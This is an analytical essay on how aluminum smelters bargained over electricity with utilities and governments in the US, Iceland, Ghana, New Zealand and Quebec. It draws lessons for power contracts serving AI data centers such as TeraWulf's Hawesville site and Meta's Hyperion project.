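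Most of the smelters never reopened for long. Beerman said Alcoa's West Coast plants "could not get the power," according to AL Circle's *Rising power costs put new smelters at risk, believes Alcoa*. Rio Tinto also later resold electricity in Quebec during a 2012 lockout at its Alma smelter, but that power came from its own dams.

An AI company with gas generators has much less to gain from selling electricity. It must buy fuel for every megawatt-hour it sells, and small on-site generators usually produce power for more than the wholesale price. Using the electricity for computing is also normally worth far more than selling it. Selling would be profitable only in rare hours of extreme scarcity, when wholesale prices in Texas, for example, can reach $5,000 per MWh. An AI company that wants to profit from spare capacity will normally rent out its chips, as SpaceX has done with Anthropic.

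A data center with a long contract for cheap grid power is closer to Kaiser's position, especially if AI revenue falls. The resale clause in such a contract deserves attention even if nobody expects to use it. Bonneville granted Kaiser the right to resell when the market price was low and that right looked nearly worthless.

### Hawesville, where the connection outlasted the metal

TeraWulf recently bought the former Century Aluminum smelter at Hawesville, Kentucky, which has a large electrical connection. It paid $200 million in cash and gave Century a 6.8% stake in the company set up to develop the site. With transaction costs, the total was about $301.9 million, or roughly $630,000 for each of the site's 480 MW, according to Data Center Frontier's *TeraWulf’s $19B Anthropic Lease Puts Its Brownfield AI Strategy to the Test*. At the earnings Thomas estimates, a data center would take in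 that much per megawatt in less than a month.

TeraWulf bought the site in February 2026 mainly to save time, and it expects the first computing capacity to open in the second half of 2027. Five transmission lines already served the site, and TeraWulf's chief operating officer, Nazar Khan, said that recreating the infrastructure would take enormous capital. In November TeraWulf signed a contract with the engineering firm Fluor to build three data center buildings there, according to Seattle DJC's *Fluor to build $4B data campus* (2026).

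TeraWulf's energy plan, filed under an order from Kentucky's governor, contains enough figures to check electricity's share of the cost. Big Rivers, a local cooperative, will buy power on the regional market and pass on the cost. TeraWulf expects a 3% school tax on its electricity to raise about $7 million a year, which implies a power bill of about $233 million a year, or $55 per MWh at full load. Anthropic will pay rent averaging about $950 million a year and spend about $10 billion on computing equipment. If that equipment lasts five years, electricity is about 7% of the total yearly cost, the same share as in Epoch AI's model.

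At today's London aluminum price, the smelter could pay $55 per MWh and still have a surplus, but that surplus would take more than eight years to repay the cost of a restart. The smelter made up to 252,000 tonnes a year and drew about 480 MW, so it used nearly 17 MWh per tonne, more than a modern plant. Electricity at $55 would cost about $920 a tonne. With other costs at $1,700 a tonne, the surplus would be about $220 a tonne, or $55 million a year. At the same cost per tonne of capacity as restarting Alcoa's idle line in Indiana, a restart would cost about $470 million.

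Import tariffs had pushed the full price of aluminum in the United States to $5,300 a tonne by early 2026, when Home was writing. At that price, and on the same assumptions, a reopened Hawesville would have recovered its restart cost within a year of full production, but Century sold the site. Home takes the sale as evidence that technology companies compete fiercely for affordable power, and they certainly made the site easier to sell. But a restart would have taken years, the next president or trade deal could remove the tariff, and the old plant's other costs may have been well above $1,700. Century has also moved its plans to a new smelter in Oklahoma, where it will own 40% of a joint venture with EGA. The site was clearly worth more for its connection than for its metal at the world price, but whether that was also true at the tariff price depends on how long Century expected the tariff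 to last.

The public will receive only part of what the buyer was probably willing to pay. Big Rivers and the local distributor, Kenergy, will collect more than $16 million a year, or about $4 per MWh at full load, on top of the cost of power. Over the agreement's first 15 years that comes to more than $240 million, compared with the $302 million, including transaction costs, that TeraWulf spent to acquire the land beside the lines. Big Rivers will also recover more than $10 million a year in transmission revenue, after losing about $40 million since the smelter closed. These are good terms for a cooperative with idle lines, and other customers should benefit, but an AI company that can afford $400 per MWh would probably have accepted a larger charge.

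The smelter's closure eliminated more than 600 local jobs. TeraWulf expects to employ about 95 people once the data center is complete, and Anthropic will add an unspecified number of jobs. Because TeraWulf pays the market price for its electricity, unlike Kaiser, it won't have cheap power to resell.

### Keeping power from rivals

Electricity can also be valuable to a company because a competitor doesn't have it. In the early American aluminum industry, Alcoa bought power from hydroelectric companies under contracts that sometimes barred them from supplying other aluminum producers. A new producer could have the ore, the money and the process and still be unable to start production.

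The federal government sued Alcoa in 1912. Within weeks the company accepted a consent decree, a settlement with the force of a court order, which declared several of its restrictive agreements unlawful and barred it from carrying them out. Alcoa remained the only American producer of new aluminum for almost three more decades, so ending the agreements did not by itself bring in competition.

In a second federal case, an appeals court in New York ruled against Alcoa in 1945. Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Aluminum Company of America* recounts the power contracts as part of the company's early history and notes at least three with such a clause. The court instead based its finding of an unlawful monopoly on Alcoa's control of over 90% of the supply of new aluminum and its repeated expansion ahead of demand, which meant that any newcomer would face capacity already in place.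 Hand could think of no more effective exclusion than "progressively to embrace each new opportunity as it opened."

After World War II, the government sold Reynolds and Kaiser, Alcoa's new competitors, aluminum plants it had built. Kaiser's Mead smelter was one of these plants, and it ran on Bonneville's power until Kaiser found a more profitable use for the electricity.

AI companies and the developers that build for them are reserving power equipment on a scale that could keep others waiting. Three manufacturers control about 80% of the market for the largest gas turbines. Thomas reports that Crusoe, which builds for OpenAI, told another supplier it had "bought all the turbines we can get". Oracle's partnership with Bloom covers up to 2.8 GW of fuel cells, nearly three years of Bloom's output at its mid-2026 rate. A rival loses $10 million to $12 million in revenue a year for each megawatt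 it cannot power, so a reservation can be worth far more than the equipment's price.

A bulk order differs from Alcoa's power contracts because it leaves the seller free to expand and to supply anyone else, even though it uses up the seller's current output. Suppliers are expanding. Bloom planned to double its production by the end of 2026, other firms are refurbishing old aircraft engines, and Boom Supersonic, an aircraft developer, has taken a $1.25 billion order for its first power turbines. No public contract in these deals is known to bar a manufacturer from selling to a competing AI lab.

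Hand's reasoning about capacity comes closer to the current situation because it doesn't depend on an exclusive clause, but it does require a dominant firm. Several labs are competing for the same machines, and none has a share close to Alcoa's. SpaceX even rents computing to Anthropic, a direct competitor. Anthropic's lease at Hawesville could run for 30 years with its renewal options, which would keep the site's grid connection from other companies, but Anthropic plans to use it. A competition authority would have more reason for concern if a company held turbines or connected sites for years without using them, or if a supplier agreed not to serve the company's rivals.

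## Judge who can walk away when a plant is built for one buyer: Iceland

When a utility builds a power station for a single factory, the factory needs the power and the utility needs the factory's payments to repay its loans. Iceland has had this arrangement since 1969. Its three aluminum smelters use roughly two-thirds of the country's electricity, and their owners have bargained with the state and its power company at every stage, from the first letter of interest to a threat of closure.

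### How a signed deal comes undone

Hold-up is one party's use of the other's sunk investment to demand better terms. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) illustrates it with a printing press. A printer installs a press for a publisher who agrees to pay $5,500 a day. Running the press costs $1,500 a day and paying for it costs $4,000, so the printer just breaks even. The next best customer in the area would pay $3,500. Once the press is in place, the publisher can claim that business is bad and offer barely more than $3,500. The printer will have to accept, because that leaves about $2,000 a day after running costs, while moving the press elsewhere would bring only $1,000.

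The printer can do the same to the publisher. A newspaper loses a great deal if it cannot print tomorrow, so a printer who reports a sudden breakdown may get a higher fee. A court might eventually enforce the contract, but not in time for tomorrow's paper.

Klein and his co-authors discuss two remedies, long-term contracts and common ownership. They argue that ownership becomes the cheaper one as equipment becomes more specialized, because contracts cannot cover every excuse for breaking them. They also expect companies that fear being trapped to choose less specialized equipment.

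Raymond Vernon, an American economist, described a similar problem between companies and governments in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), drawing on oil and mining. Before a foreign company invests, it has money and expertise that the government lacks, and it can go to another country, so the government offers generous terms. Once the mine is open, the company cannot take it away, the risk that justified the terms has passed, and local officials have learned the business. The government then raises taxes or, at the extreme, seizes the mine. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain, and Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2009) describe it as the best-known model of relations between multinational companies and host governments.

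Bargaining power does not pass to the government in every industry. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, studied 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries. Bargaining power did explain the terms they got, but he found no built-in tendency for it to pass to the government. The usual explanation is that manufacturers keep bringing new technology or access to export markets that the host still wants. Governments also have reason to hold back. Thomas and Worrall, in *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*, point out that even a government that gains by seizing an investment today has a long-term interest in good relations with investors.

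For a power station with one main customer, the threats look roughly like this:

| Stage | Buyer's threat | Threat from the supplier or government |
|---|---|---|
| Before signing | Build in another country | Build no plant, or a smaller one for other users |
| After construction | Close, and leave the plant without a customer | Higher prices or taxes, or a cut in supply |
| Near the contract's end | Leave, or stop reinvesting | Sell the output of a paid-off plant to someone else |

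A threat carries weight only if the party making it has a tolerable alternative, so an official should look for the alternative first.

### The 1966 agreement and the Búrfell dam

Alusuisse wrote to the Icelandic government in October 1960 to propose a smelter. *Foreign Investment and the Bargaining Process* (Skúlason, 1994) uses government papers and interviews to reconstruct the talks that followed. The company had plenty of alternatives. It was building a smelter at Husnes in Norway, negotiating in Germany and Sweden, and looking at sites in Africa.

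Iceland could instead have developed the Búrfell site on the Þjórsá river for only its own population of fewer than 200,000. The government calculated that the additional electricity for ordinary customers would then cost 28% more between 1969 and 1985 than if a smelter shared the station. Some officials also feared that cheap nuclear power would make Iceland's rivers worthless to industry within 20 or 30 years.

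Alusuisse wanted to pay $2.00 per MWh. The Icelandic government's engineering advisers recommended $2.80 to $2.90, and no less than $2.50. The World Bank, which Iceland needed as a lender, then insisted on at least $2.50 for power and about $3.70 for power and taxes combined. Alusuisse's limit for the two together was $3.20. The parties settled on $3.00 for the first six years and $2.50 after that, with taxes rising as the power price fell. The bank's condition probably helped Iceland, because its negotiators could truthfully tell Alusuisse that at $2.00 there would be no loan and no power station.

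The government put the whole agreement, including the power contract, before Althingi, Iceland's parliament, in *Frumvarp til laga um lagagildi samnings milli ríkisstjórnar Íslands og Swiss Aluminium* (1966). The smelter would use 61% of the Búrfell power station's energy and, over 25 years, repay 72% of the station's construction cost with interest. It would pay in dollars, the currency of most of the station's foreign loans, and its payments would exceed the interest and principal on those loans by about 400 million krónur.

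Several clauses made it expensive for either side to leave. Alusuisse's Icelandic subsidiary, ISAL, had to pay for a minimum quantity of power whether or not it used it, and Alusuisse guaranteed ISAL's debts. Alusuisse also promised never to cut production in Iceland by a larger proportion than at its other smelters taken together. Landsvirkjun could stop deliveries after 45 days of unpaid bills, and the state guaranteed that Landsvirkjun would meet its obligations. International arbitrators would settle disputes under Icelandic law. Alusuisse gave way on this point a day after the government threatened to abandon the project over it.

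The price left Landsvirkjun little room for error. By the government's figures, power from Búrfell would cost 10.3 aurar (hundredths of a króna) per kilowatt-hour if the station paid off its costs over 25 years at 6% interest. After six years the smelter would pay 10.75 aurar, about 4% more than that cost. An opposition member of parliament calculated that a 3.3% overrun in construction costs would push the price below cost, and the government's own figures roughly support his calculation. The government replied that the dam would earn almost pure profit once it was paid off after 25 years. Parliament approved the agreement while the government had a majority of one.

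### The dispute of the 1980s

The company depended on Iceland as soon as the smelter opened, and the workers were the first to take advantage of this. Ten trade unions represented them, and each knew that a strike could ruin the cells. The unions negotiated with ISAL for a year before agreeing, in 1969, to bargain through one body. Alusuisse had foreseen the risk of a strike and had asked the government in 1961 whether a decree could prevent one.

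The oil shocks of the 1970s made Iceland's hydropower much more valuable than the contract price, and the state sought better terms. A first revision in 1975 raised the price, but ISAL was still paying only about $6.50 per MWh by the early 1980s.

The open quarrel began over the price of alumina, which ISAL bought from Alusuisse's operations in Australia. In December 1980 the energy minister, Hjörleifur Guttormsson, announced that the price appeared to have risen by 54.1% during the voyage to Iceland, according to Multinational Monitor's *Alusuisse Dodges Iceland Taxes* (1981). The government argued that Alusuisse was overcharging its own subsidiary to reduce its Icelandic profit. Dynamics of Industrial Location's *The Icelandic Aluminium Company (ISAL)*, a companion page to a geography textbook, calls the excess "phantom freight".

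The government had foreseen this risk in 1966 and decided to tax the smelter by the tonne, because it expected trouble measuring the profit of a company that bought from and sold to its own parent. But it also agreed to give ISAL a tax credit when the charge exceeded half of its net income. An inflated alumina bill reduced the reported income and so increased the credit. A data center that sells its computing only to its parent company raises the same difficulty, because the parent sets the price. A charge per megawatt avoids this difficulty as long as it has no exception based on profit.

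The two sides settled in November 1984. Under Althingi's *Frumvarp til laga um lagagildi viðaukasamnings milli ríkisstjórnar Íslands og Swiss Aluminium* (1984), neither admitted breaking the agreement. The smelter's tax would now be tested each year against a range of 35% to 55% of its net profit. The government could send in international auditors at its own expense, but it would lose the right to challenge a year's tax if they did not report by September 1 of the following year. ISAL kept a tax credit of about $4.1 million after Alusuisse accepted a reduction.

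The new power price moved with the price of aluminum, between a floor of about $12.50 per MWh and a ceiling of about $18.50. If the original $2.50 had kept up with American consumer prices, it would have reached about $8 by 1984, so even the floor gave Iceland a real increase of more than half. This is the shift that Vernon predicted.

But it took almost four years, and Alusuisse threatened to close the smelter during that time. ISAL's chairman later said that without the dispute Alusuisse would have asked to expand in 1982 or 1983. He had an interest in saying so, but the dates fit. The smelter's capacity grew from 30,000 tonnes to 88,000 by 1980 and did not grow again until 1993. Skúlason concluded that Iceland's bargaining power had increased only a little since the 1960s, because aluminum companies could still play one country off against another.

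Opponents in Althingi found another weakness in the new contract. Either side could ask for a price review only every five years, and only if an unforeseeable change caused it undue hardship. Steady inflation would not qualify because it is foreseeable. At 5% a year, the rate the critics assumed, the $18.50 ceiling would have been worth about $11.40 in 1984 money after ten years.

### Kárahnjúkar, a dam for Alcoa

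Iceland repeated the Búrfell arrangement on a larger scale in the early 2000s. The government wanted a smelter in the east of the country, where the population was falling, and had spent years preparing a hydroelectric project at Kárahnjúkar to supply it. Norsk Hydro, the intended partner, pulled back in 2002. By then the government had staked its political standing on the project and had overruled its own planning agency, which had rejected it on environmental grounds. Alcoa stepped in within months and signed in March 2003. A government weakens its bargaining position when it publicly commits to a project before it has a buyer, even if construction hasn't started.

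Landsvirkjun built a 690 MW station and a main dam nearly 200 meters high for about $2 billion. The station produces about 4,600 GWh a year, which raised Iceland's electricity generation by nearly half. Almost all of it goes to Alcoa's smelter at Reyðarfjörður, which opened in 2007 and can make about 346,000 tonnes of aluminum a year. The contract runs for 40 years, and the power price depends on the price of aluminum.

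Both companies are tied to the site. Alcoa cannot move the smelter, and the transmission lines from eastern Iceland are too weak for Landsvirkjun to send that much power to customers elsewhere. Landsvirkjun's income from the smelter rises and falls with the aluminum price, while the state-owned company carries a large debt. Its management later called the project's return too low.

### Rio Tinto's threat to close Straumsvík

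With its extensions, the 1966 agreement for the Straumsvík smelter could run until 2014. By 2010 Alusuisse had become part of Alcan, and Alcan part of Rio Tinto. Landsvirkjun had paid off Búrfell long before, while Rio Tinto wanted more power for an expansion. That September, Landsvirkjun (2010) announced a new contract that no longer tied the power price to the aluminum price. It set a price in dollars that rose with American consumer prices and applied until 2036. The contract covered 2,932 GWh a year for existing production, about 17% of Iceland's generation at the time, and 658 GWh for the expansion.

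This was a good result for the supplier. According to Askja Energy, an Icelandic energy website, the Straumsvík smelter from then on paid a higher price for power than any other smelter in the country. In 2017 Century Aluminum's smelter paid the lowest price and Alcoa's paid slightly more.

But the new formula left Rio Tinto with the whole risk of a fall in the metal price. Aluminum fell from about $1,800 a tonne at the start of 2020 to less than $1,500 that April. A $300 fall lowers the value of electricity to a modern smelter by about $21 per MWh, while Straumsvík's power price kept rising with inflation. In February 2020 Rio Tinto announced a review of the smelter that included possible closure. In July it complained to Iceland's competition authority that Landsvirkjun was abusing a dominant position through discriminatory prices and long contracts, according to the mining magazine E&MJ.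 Its aluminum chief, Alf Barrios, said that ISAL paid significantly more for power than the other Icelandic smelters, according to AlCircle's *Rio Tinto lodges complaint with ICA over ISAL aluminium smelter power agreement*.

Rio Tinto had agreed to buy power until 2036, so closing the smelter would not by itself have ended its payments. The complaint was probably a way to challenge the contract itself. Landsvirkjun had no other customer ready to take that much power, though Iceland also sells electricity to data centers. In February 2021 the two companies agreed on a lower price and more flexible deliveries, as Engineering News' *Rio Tinto reaches new power agreement for Iceland smelter* reported, and Rio Tinto withdrew the complaint. By most accounts, part of the power price is again tied to the price of aluminum.

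| Contract for Straumsvík | Price per MWh | Who carries the main risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | $3.00, then $2.50, in fixed dollars | Landsvirkjun, if prices in general rise |
| 1984 | About $12.50 to $18.50, moving with aluminum | Shared, within the limits |
| 2010 | Dollar price rising with American inflation | Rio Tinto, if aluminum falls |
| 2021 | Lower, and probably tied in part to aluminum | Shared |

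Every formula eventually produced a price that one side could not accept, and that side reopened the contract. An official drafting a 20-year contract should therefore expect at least one renegotiation and decide in advance what can trigger it.

The public knew less about the later power contracts than about the first. Parliament printed the 1966 price and the government's cost estimates, which let the opposition check the margin. In 2011, the rates that state-owned companies offered the smelters were not public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iceland divided over aluminum's role in its future* (2011), and critics suspected sweetheart deals. During the 2020 dispute, Landsvirkjun asked Rio Tinto to let it publish their contract. Secrecy had mainly made it harder for the public company to defend its price. In 2021, Norðurál, Century's Icelandic subsidiary, agreed with its suppliers to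 lift the confidentiality of several contracts.

A buyer can also limit hold-up by buying from several suppliers, as Norðurál does. Landsvirkjun provides a little more than a third of its power. Their contract followed the Nordic market price until the end of 2023. Landsvirkjun's *More energy for Value-adding Production* (2021) describes an extension that fixed the price for the next three years.

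### Ghana and New Zealand

Ghana's government built the Akosombo dam on the Volta river in the 1960s, and the dam's main customer was a smelter whose principal owner was Kaiser. The smelter's company, Valco, had a 30-year power contract that started at about $2.63 per MWh. A new military government demanded a renegotiation in 1982. Drought strengthened the government's position, because the lake fell so low that the power authority cut Valco off and the smelter shut down. In 1985 Valco agreed to pay about $17, more than three times the roughly $5 it had been paying. The price again moved in the government's favor, as Vernon predicted. Near the end of the contract, the advantage shifted away from the government. The parties could not agree on a lasting new price, and Kaiser closed the smelter in 2003. In 2004 Kaiser sold its share to the government, which could seldom afford to run the smelter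 at full capacity.

In New Zealand the advantage stayed with the buyer for longer. The Tiwai Point smelter, which Rio Tinto runs, uses about 13% of the country's electricity. Its power comes mainly from the Manapouri station, which the state built to supply it. In 2013, shortly before the government sold shares in Meridian, the power company that owns Manapouri, Rio Tinto put the smelter's future in doubt. It got cheaper power and NZ$30 million from the government. In July 2020 Rio Tinto announced that it would close the smelter in August 2021. Meridian cut the price again in January 2021, and the smelter stayed open.

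The threat was credible because transmission lines out of the far south could not carry all of Manapouri's output, so closing the smelter would have left surplus power that depressed prices and Meridian's profits. The grid company has since strengthened the lines, which let Meridian sell more power elsewhere. In 2024 Rio Tinto, still the smelter's owner, signed contracts lasting until 2044, at a higher price than in 2021, and agreed to cut its consumption when the country is short of power. A transmission line to other customers can help a supplier more in such talks than a stricter contract clause.

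### Meta's gas plants in Louisiana

The closest AI case to Búrfell is Hyperion, a data center Meta is building in northeastern Louisiana that will need about two gigawatts. Because of it, Entergy Louisiana, the regulated local utility, is building three gas plants with a combined capacity of 2,262 MW, at a cost of about $3.2 billion. Two will be near the data center and the third in the south of the state. Entergy will own the plants, and a Meta subsidiary will buy electricity under a 15-year contract.

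Louisiana's elected Public Service Commission approved the plan by four votes to one in August 2025 and exempted Entergy from its usual competitive bidding requirement. Meta must make minimum payments that cover the annual cost of the three plants for 15 years, pay a fee if it leaves early, and back its subsidiary's obligations. Entergy's other customers will help pay for a transmission line that costs about $550 million.

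Gas plants of this kind should run for 30 years or more. If Entergy spreads the cost evenly over 30 years, about $1.6 billion will still be unrecovered when the contract ends. If Meta does not renew, Entergy can ask the commission to let it recover the rest from its roughly 1.1 million other customers. That averages about $1,450 per customer before interest and profit, although industrial customers would pay a large part of the total.

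Entergy argues that it needs new plants anyway, to serve growing industry and replace old units. If that is still true in the 2040s, the remaining half of the plants' life will be an asset that Meta paid to create. Consumer and environmental groups that opposed the plan doubt that the demand will exist. Nobody can know today who is right, but under the approval, customers who did not ask for the plants bear most of the risk of a wrong forecast.

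Iceland was better protected in 1966 than Louisiana is now. Its contract with the smelter lasted as long as the loans, and the smelter's payments fully covered the foreign loans. After 25 years, Iceland had a dam that needed no purchased fuel. The Louisiana contract covers about half the plants' expected life, and whoever owns the plants after that will have to buy gas.

Meta's lease on the buildings is shorter still. In October 2025 it sold 80% of the Hyperion project to funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl and agreed to lease the site back for an initial four years, with options to extend. It also guaranteed part of the buildings' value for 16 years. Meta can therefore leave early, but only by paying Blue Owl's investors and Entergy.

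### Why chips change who is locked in

Unlike a smelter's owner, who invests for decades, a data center's owner has to keep replacing the chips. If Hyperion's chips last five years, Meta will choose where to install new ones about three times during the power contract. Each time, it can install them somewhere else and run the old chips until they are worthless. AI companies are therefore more like Kobrin's manufacturers, whose host countries wanted their next investment, than like Vernon's mining companies.

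Chips are also easy to move, but they are useless without a building that has power and cooling, so while connected sites are scarce, an AI company is nearly as stuck as a smelter. Even if it could move its chips to another finished site and lose only two months of work, the lost revenue would be large. Under Microsoft's contract with Nebius, a megawatt earns about $11.6 million a year, so the move would cost $1.9 million per megawatt. That is more than the price of three years of electricity in Epoch AI's model. A supplier could therefore suddenly raise its price by a large amount before the company would be better off moving.

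The supplier loses this advantage if it gives the company time. With two years' warning, a company can prepare another building and install its next chips there at little extra cost. If sites become plentiful, it can do so without much planning. The utility's position does not improve in the same way, because its plant cannot move and it still has the same debt.

So the obsolescing bargain may work in reverse for data centers. The government or utility has the most bargaining power before it signs, while it still controls the early connection the company wants, and again for a few years after the chips arrive. Its power declines as the chips age. In Iceland, Alusuisse could not move its smelter, which helped secure the deal after the signing. Louisiana has to rely on the contract alone, through minimum payments, parent-company guarantees and exit fees. Some utilities now apply such terms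 to all very large customers through large-load tariffs.

Some suppliers of on-site gas power have protected themselves by choosing less specialized equipment, as Klein and his co-authors would expect. A company with truck-mounted generators can move them to another customer when a contract ends. Entergy's three plants will stay where they are, so the timing of Meta's decision matters. Rio Tinto gave New Zealand 13 months' notice of closing Tiwai Point, but an AI company could plan to leave without any visible sign until the new chips failed to arrive. To give the utility time to find another buyer, a commission can require notice several years before a contract ends and have the customer keep paying if the notice comes late.

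## Judge what owning the plant adds: Quebec

The companies that ran Iceland's Straumsvík smelter never owned the Búrfell dam, so whenever prices moved against them they had to renegotiate their contract with a state company. Alcan mostly avoided this in Quebec by owning its power stations. It still needed the province's permission to use the water, and the province could set terms each time Alcan wanted more water.

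### How a customer became an owner

Alcan's predecessor, the American company that became Alcoa, at first bought its power in Quebec. In 1899 it signed a long-term contract with Shawinigan Water & Power, a private utility on the Saint-Maurice River, and made its first aluminum there in 1901. By 1926 it wanted to expand but could not get acceptable terms from the utility. Prémont (2021) explains in *L’ancrage de la production d’aluminium primaire par les ressources hydrauliques* that the utility had found a better market in Montreal. Power already cost twice the price agreed in 1900, while aluminum was getting cheaper. The company concluded that even a contract for ten or twenty years left it exposed, and decided to control a river itself.

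The Saguenay, farther north, was available because Quebec had sold about 40 km of the riverbed between 1900 and 1903, and whoever owned the bed could use the force of the water. Politicians argued that such sales cost the province nothing and brought work to remote districts. James Buchanan Duke, an American tobacco and electricity magnate, took over the rights in 1914. They were worth much less without the right to store water upstream in Lac Saint-Jean, because storage would at least double the river's potential power. For years, the province's engineers held out for better terms. Duke's company then appealed directly to the premier, whose former law firm had represented Duke, and in December 1922 the cabinet let the company raise the lake by up to 17.5 feet, which flooded farmland.

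Duke still needed someone to use the power. In 1925 he made a deal with Alcoa, which started building a smelter at Arvida. Duke died that October, and over the next few years his rights passed to Alcoa's Canadian business, which later became Alcan.

For later stations the province only leased the water. A premier had promised to stop selling rivers outright in 1906, but officials feared losing investors, and only three of the 33 grants made between 1905 and 1909 were leases. By the 1950s leasing was the rule. Alcan had built two more reservoirs during the Second World War, and it now wanted stations on the Péribonka, the river they fed. Laws passed in 1950 and 1956 allowed three stations on these terms:

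- Each lease ran for three periods of 25 years. Alcan could claim the second period, but the government decided whether to grant the third and on what conditions.
- The government could cancel the last period if it disliked how Alcan used the water, or if Alcan refused a higher rent.
- Alcan could not send the electricity out of the region, except to its own plants, and under the 1950 law it had to supply local businesses that needed power.

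Premier Maurice Duplessis told the legislature that mining and forestry created four times as many jobs per horsepower as aluminum, so he wanted them to get some of the electricity. By the mid-1970s Alcan had six power stations. According to Prémont, the company owned the riverbed under 57% of their capacity and leased the sites for the other 43%. The province therefore had a date for reopening the terms on only the leased share.

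### Why nationalization left the dams alone

Quebec nationalized most of its private electricity industry in 1963. René Lévesque, the natural resources minister, objected to high rates and poor service outside Montreal, and the Liberal government won an election on the issue. Hydro-Québec took over eleven companies on May 1, according to hydroelectricite.ca's *the nationalization of electricity*. One of them was Shawinigan Water & Power, Alcan's old supplier.

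Lévesque had also complained about companies that generated their own power, including Alcan, according to Hydro-Québec's *second nationalization*. But the government wanted uniform rates and one utility for the whole province, so it bought the businesses that sold electricity to the public. Taking Alcan's dams would have done little to lower household bills in Montreal or Quebec City and would have put the Saguenay's main industry at risk. Alcan kept its six stations and bought extra power from Hydro-Québec at below-market rates, as Electricity Forum's *Alcan’s mega savings on megawatts* noted in 2008.

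A plant that serves only its owner has no ratepayers to anger, which probably makes it a less attractive target for a government. This would protect an AI company's gas plant too, at least until the plant sells to the public or people blame it for higher bills.

### What Quebec obtained before the takeover

Under the original leases, the government could have set new conditions for the Péribonka stations when the second periods ended in 2003 and 2010. It gave up much of this advantage when the legislature amended the arrangements in 1984 and 2006 in ways that kept the rights with the company. Prémont calls the result almost a return to the nineteenth-century system of outright ownership.

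The second change was part of a larger deal that Alcan and the province signed in December 2006. Quebec extended the Péribonka rights to 2058 and promised Alcan another 225 MW from Hydro-Québec until 2045. It also lent the company C$400 million for 30 years without interest and offered C$112 million in tax assistance. In return, Alcan promised to invest C$2.1 billion and to create or keep 740 direct jobs for three years, according to *Secret agreements between Rio Tinto Alcan and government* (2012), a statement by USW/Métallos, the Quebec branch of the United Steelworkers.

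If Alcan repaid the whole interest-free loan at the end of the 30 years, and could otherwise have borrowed at 5%, the loan was worth about C$307 million. With the tax assistance, that is about C$566,000 per job, not counting the water or the electricity. Judging the deal by its cost per job is a little unfair to the government, which was mainly paying for new smelting capacity that would probably employ people for decades. But the contract guaranteed the jobs for only three years.

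The province did better at protecting itself against a change of owner. A companion agreement, the continuity agreement, let Quebec withdraw power and water rights if someone bought Alcan without accepting the company's commitments in the province. Soon afterward, in May 2007, Alcoa made a hostile bid, but Rio Tinto won with a $38 billion offer made in July. Rio Tinto accepted the commitments and kept the headquarters of its aluminum business in Montreal.

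### The Alma lockout

The smelter at Alma could make 438,000 tonnes of aluminum a year, which takes about 700 MW. Rio Tinto locked out its workers there at the end of December 2011 and ran the plant with managers at about a third of capacity until the dispute ended in July. The cut in production freed roughly 465 MW.

Rio Tinto Alcan (2012), as the aluminum business was then called, said it locked out the workers to protect the "safety and integrity" of its operations. It had been bargaining since October, and the union had rejected its final offer. The safety argument has some force, because a planned reduction avoids the ruined smelting cells that a sudden walkout can cause. The main issue in the dispute was the company's growing use of outside contractors, who earned much less than union members.

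On February 29 the Montreal newspaper Le Devoir published the confidential terms of the 2006 deal. The deal treated a lockout as force majeure, an event beyond a company's control, such as a war or an earthquake, that excuses it from its obligations. Rio Tinto could therefore lock out its workers without breaking its promises to the province. The deal also required Hydro-Québec to buy the company's surplus electricity whether or not the utility needed it.

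The union argued that Rio Tinto had planned the lockout, citing low aluminum prices, the plant's unusually large number of managers, and the company's ability to sell power for four times what it cost to produce. The last point depends on a clause that was already five years old, so it can't show what the company intended in 2012. It does show that a lockout cost the company less than it would have without the power sales.

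Premier Jean Charest's government treated the lockout as a private dispute and held that Hydro-Québec had to honor its contract. An obligation to buy Alcan's surplus power can reasonably be defended in general, because Quebec had restricted electricity exports since 1926 and the Péribonka leases kept Alcan's power in the region, so in a wet year the company had nobody else to sell to. But the government did not explain convincingly why the obligation should also cover a surplus that the company created by locking out its workers.

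The size of the purchases is disputed. Rio Tinto delivered 387 MW to Hydro-Québec in 2012, compared with about 200 MW in a normal year, according to Syndicat des Métallos' *Vente d'électricité record de RTA à Hydro en 2012* (2013). The union put the cost at C$130 million, based on the large industrial rate of about C$43 per MWh. In 2018 it said C$148 million over six months. If deliveries averaged 387 MW over the year, they would have cost about C$146 million at that rate, so the C$148 million probably covers all of 2012.

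The lockout caused only part of that. The extra 187 MW comes to about 1.6 TWh, or roughly C$70 million. Hydro-Québec could also recover some of the money by exporting power or keeping more water in its own reservoirs, though it already had more electricity than it could easily sell.

The power sales helped Rio Tinto withstand the lockout but did not give it a reason to stop smelting. Aluminum sold for about $2,000 a tonne in 2012, or about $144 per megawatt-hour of electricity used, before the smelter's other costs. After those costs, smelting was probably still worth somewhat more than selling the power at C$43 per MWh. Kaiser had earned more than ten times that price for its electricity in the Pacific Northwest. But if the union's ratio is right, Rio Tinto's power cost about C$11 per MWh to produce, so the extra sales brought in about C$50 million more than the electricity cost, while the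 locked-out workers had no comparable income.

### Bécancour, where the smelter bought its power

Six years later, on January 11, 2018, the owners of the smelter at Bécancour, Quebec, locked out 1,030 workers in a dispute over pensions and seniority and cut production by about two-thirds. The smelter owns no dams and buys its electricity from Hydro-Québec. Alcoa holds about 75% of the smelter and Rio Tinto the rest.

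The contract was take-or-pay, but it let the owners declare force majeure during a lockout and stop paying for unused power. Dominic Lemieux, a union official, objected that "a lockout is not an earthquake; it is an informed business decision." United Steelworkers' *Hydro-Québec losses since Jan. 11 reach $41.7 million* (2018) summarizes a union-commissioned analysis that put Hydro-Québec's losses at about C$600,000 a day. The owners also avoided a penalty of C$41.9 million a year for producing less than 380,000 tonnes.

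| | Alma | Bécancour |
|---|---|---|
| Who owned the power supply | Mainly Rio Tinto | Hydro-Québec |
| Length of the lockout | About 6 months | About 18 months |
| Capacity or normal output | 438,000 tonnes a year | 440,000 tonnes a year |
| Effect on Hydro-Québec | About C$70 million in extra purchases | About C$220 million a year in lost sales |
| Effect on the smelter's owners | Income of about C$43 per MWh | No income, but no bill for unused power |

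The utility lost more money per month at Bécancour than at Alma, even though the utility owned the power stations at Bécancour. A smelter that buys its power can cost the public as much as one that owns dams if its contract excuses it from paying. Owning dams gave the company at Alma income while most of the smelter stood idle, whereas Bécancour's owners only saved money.

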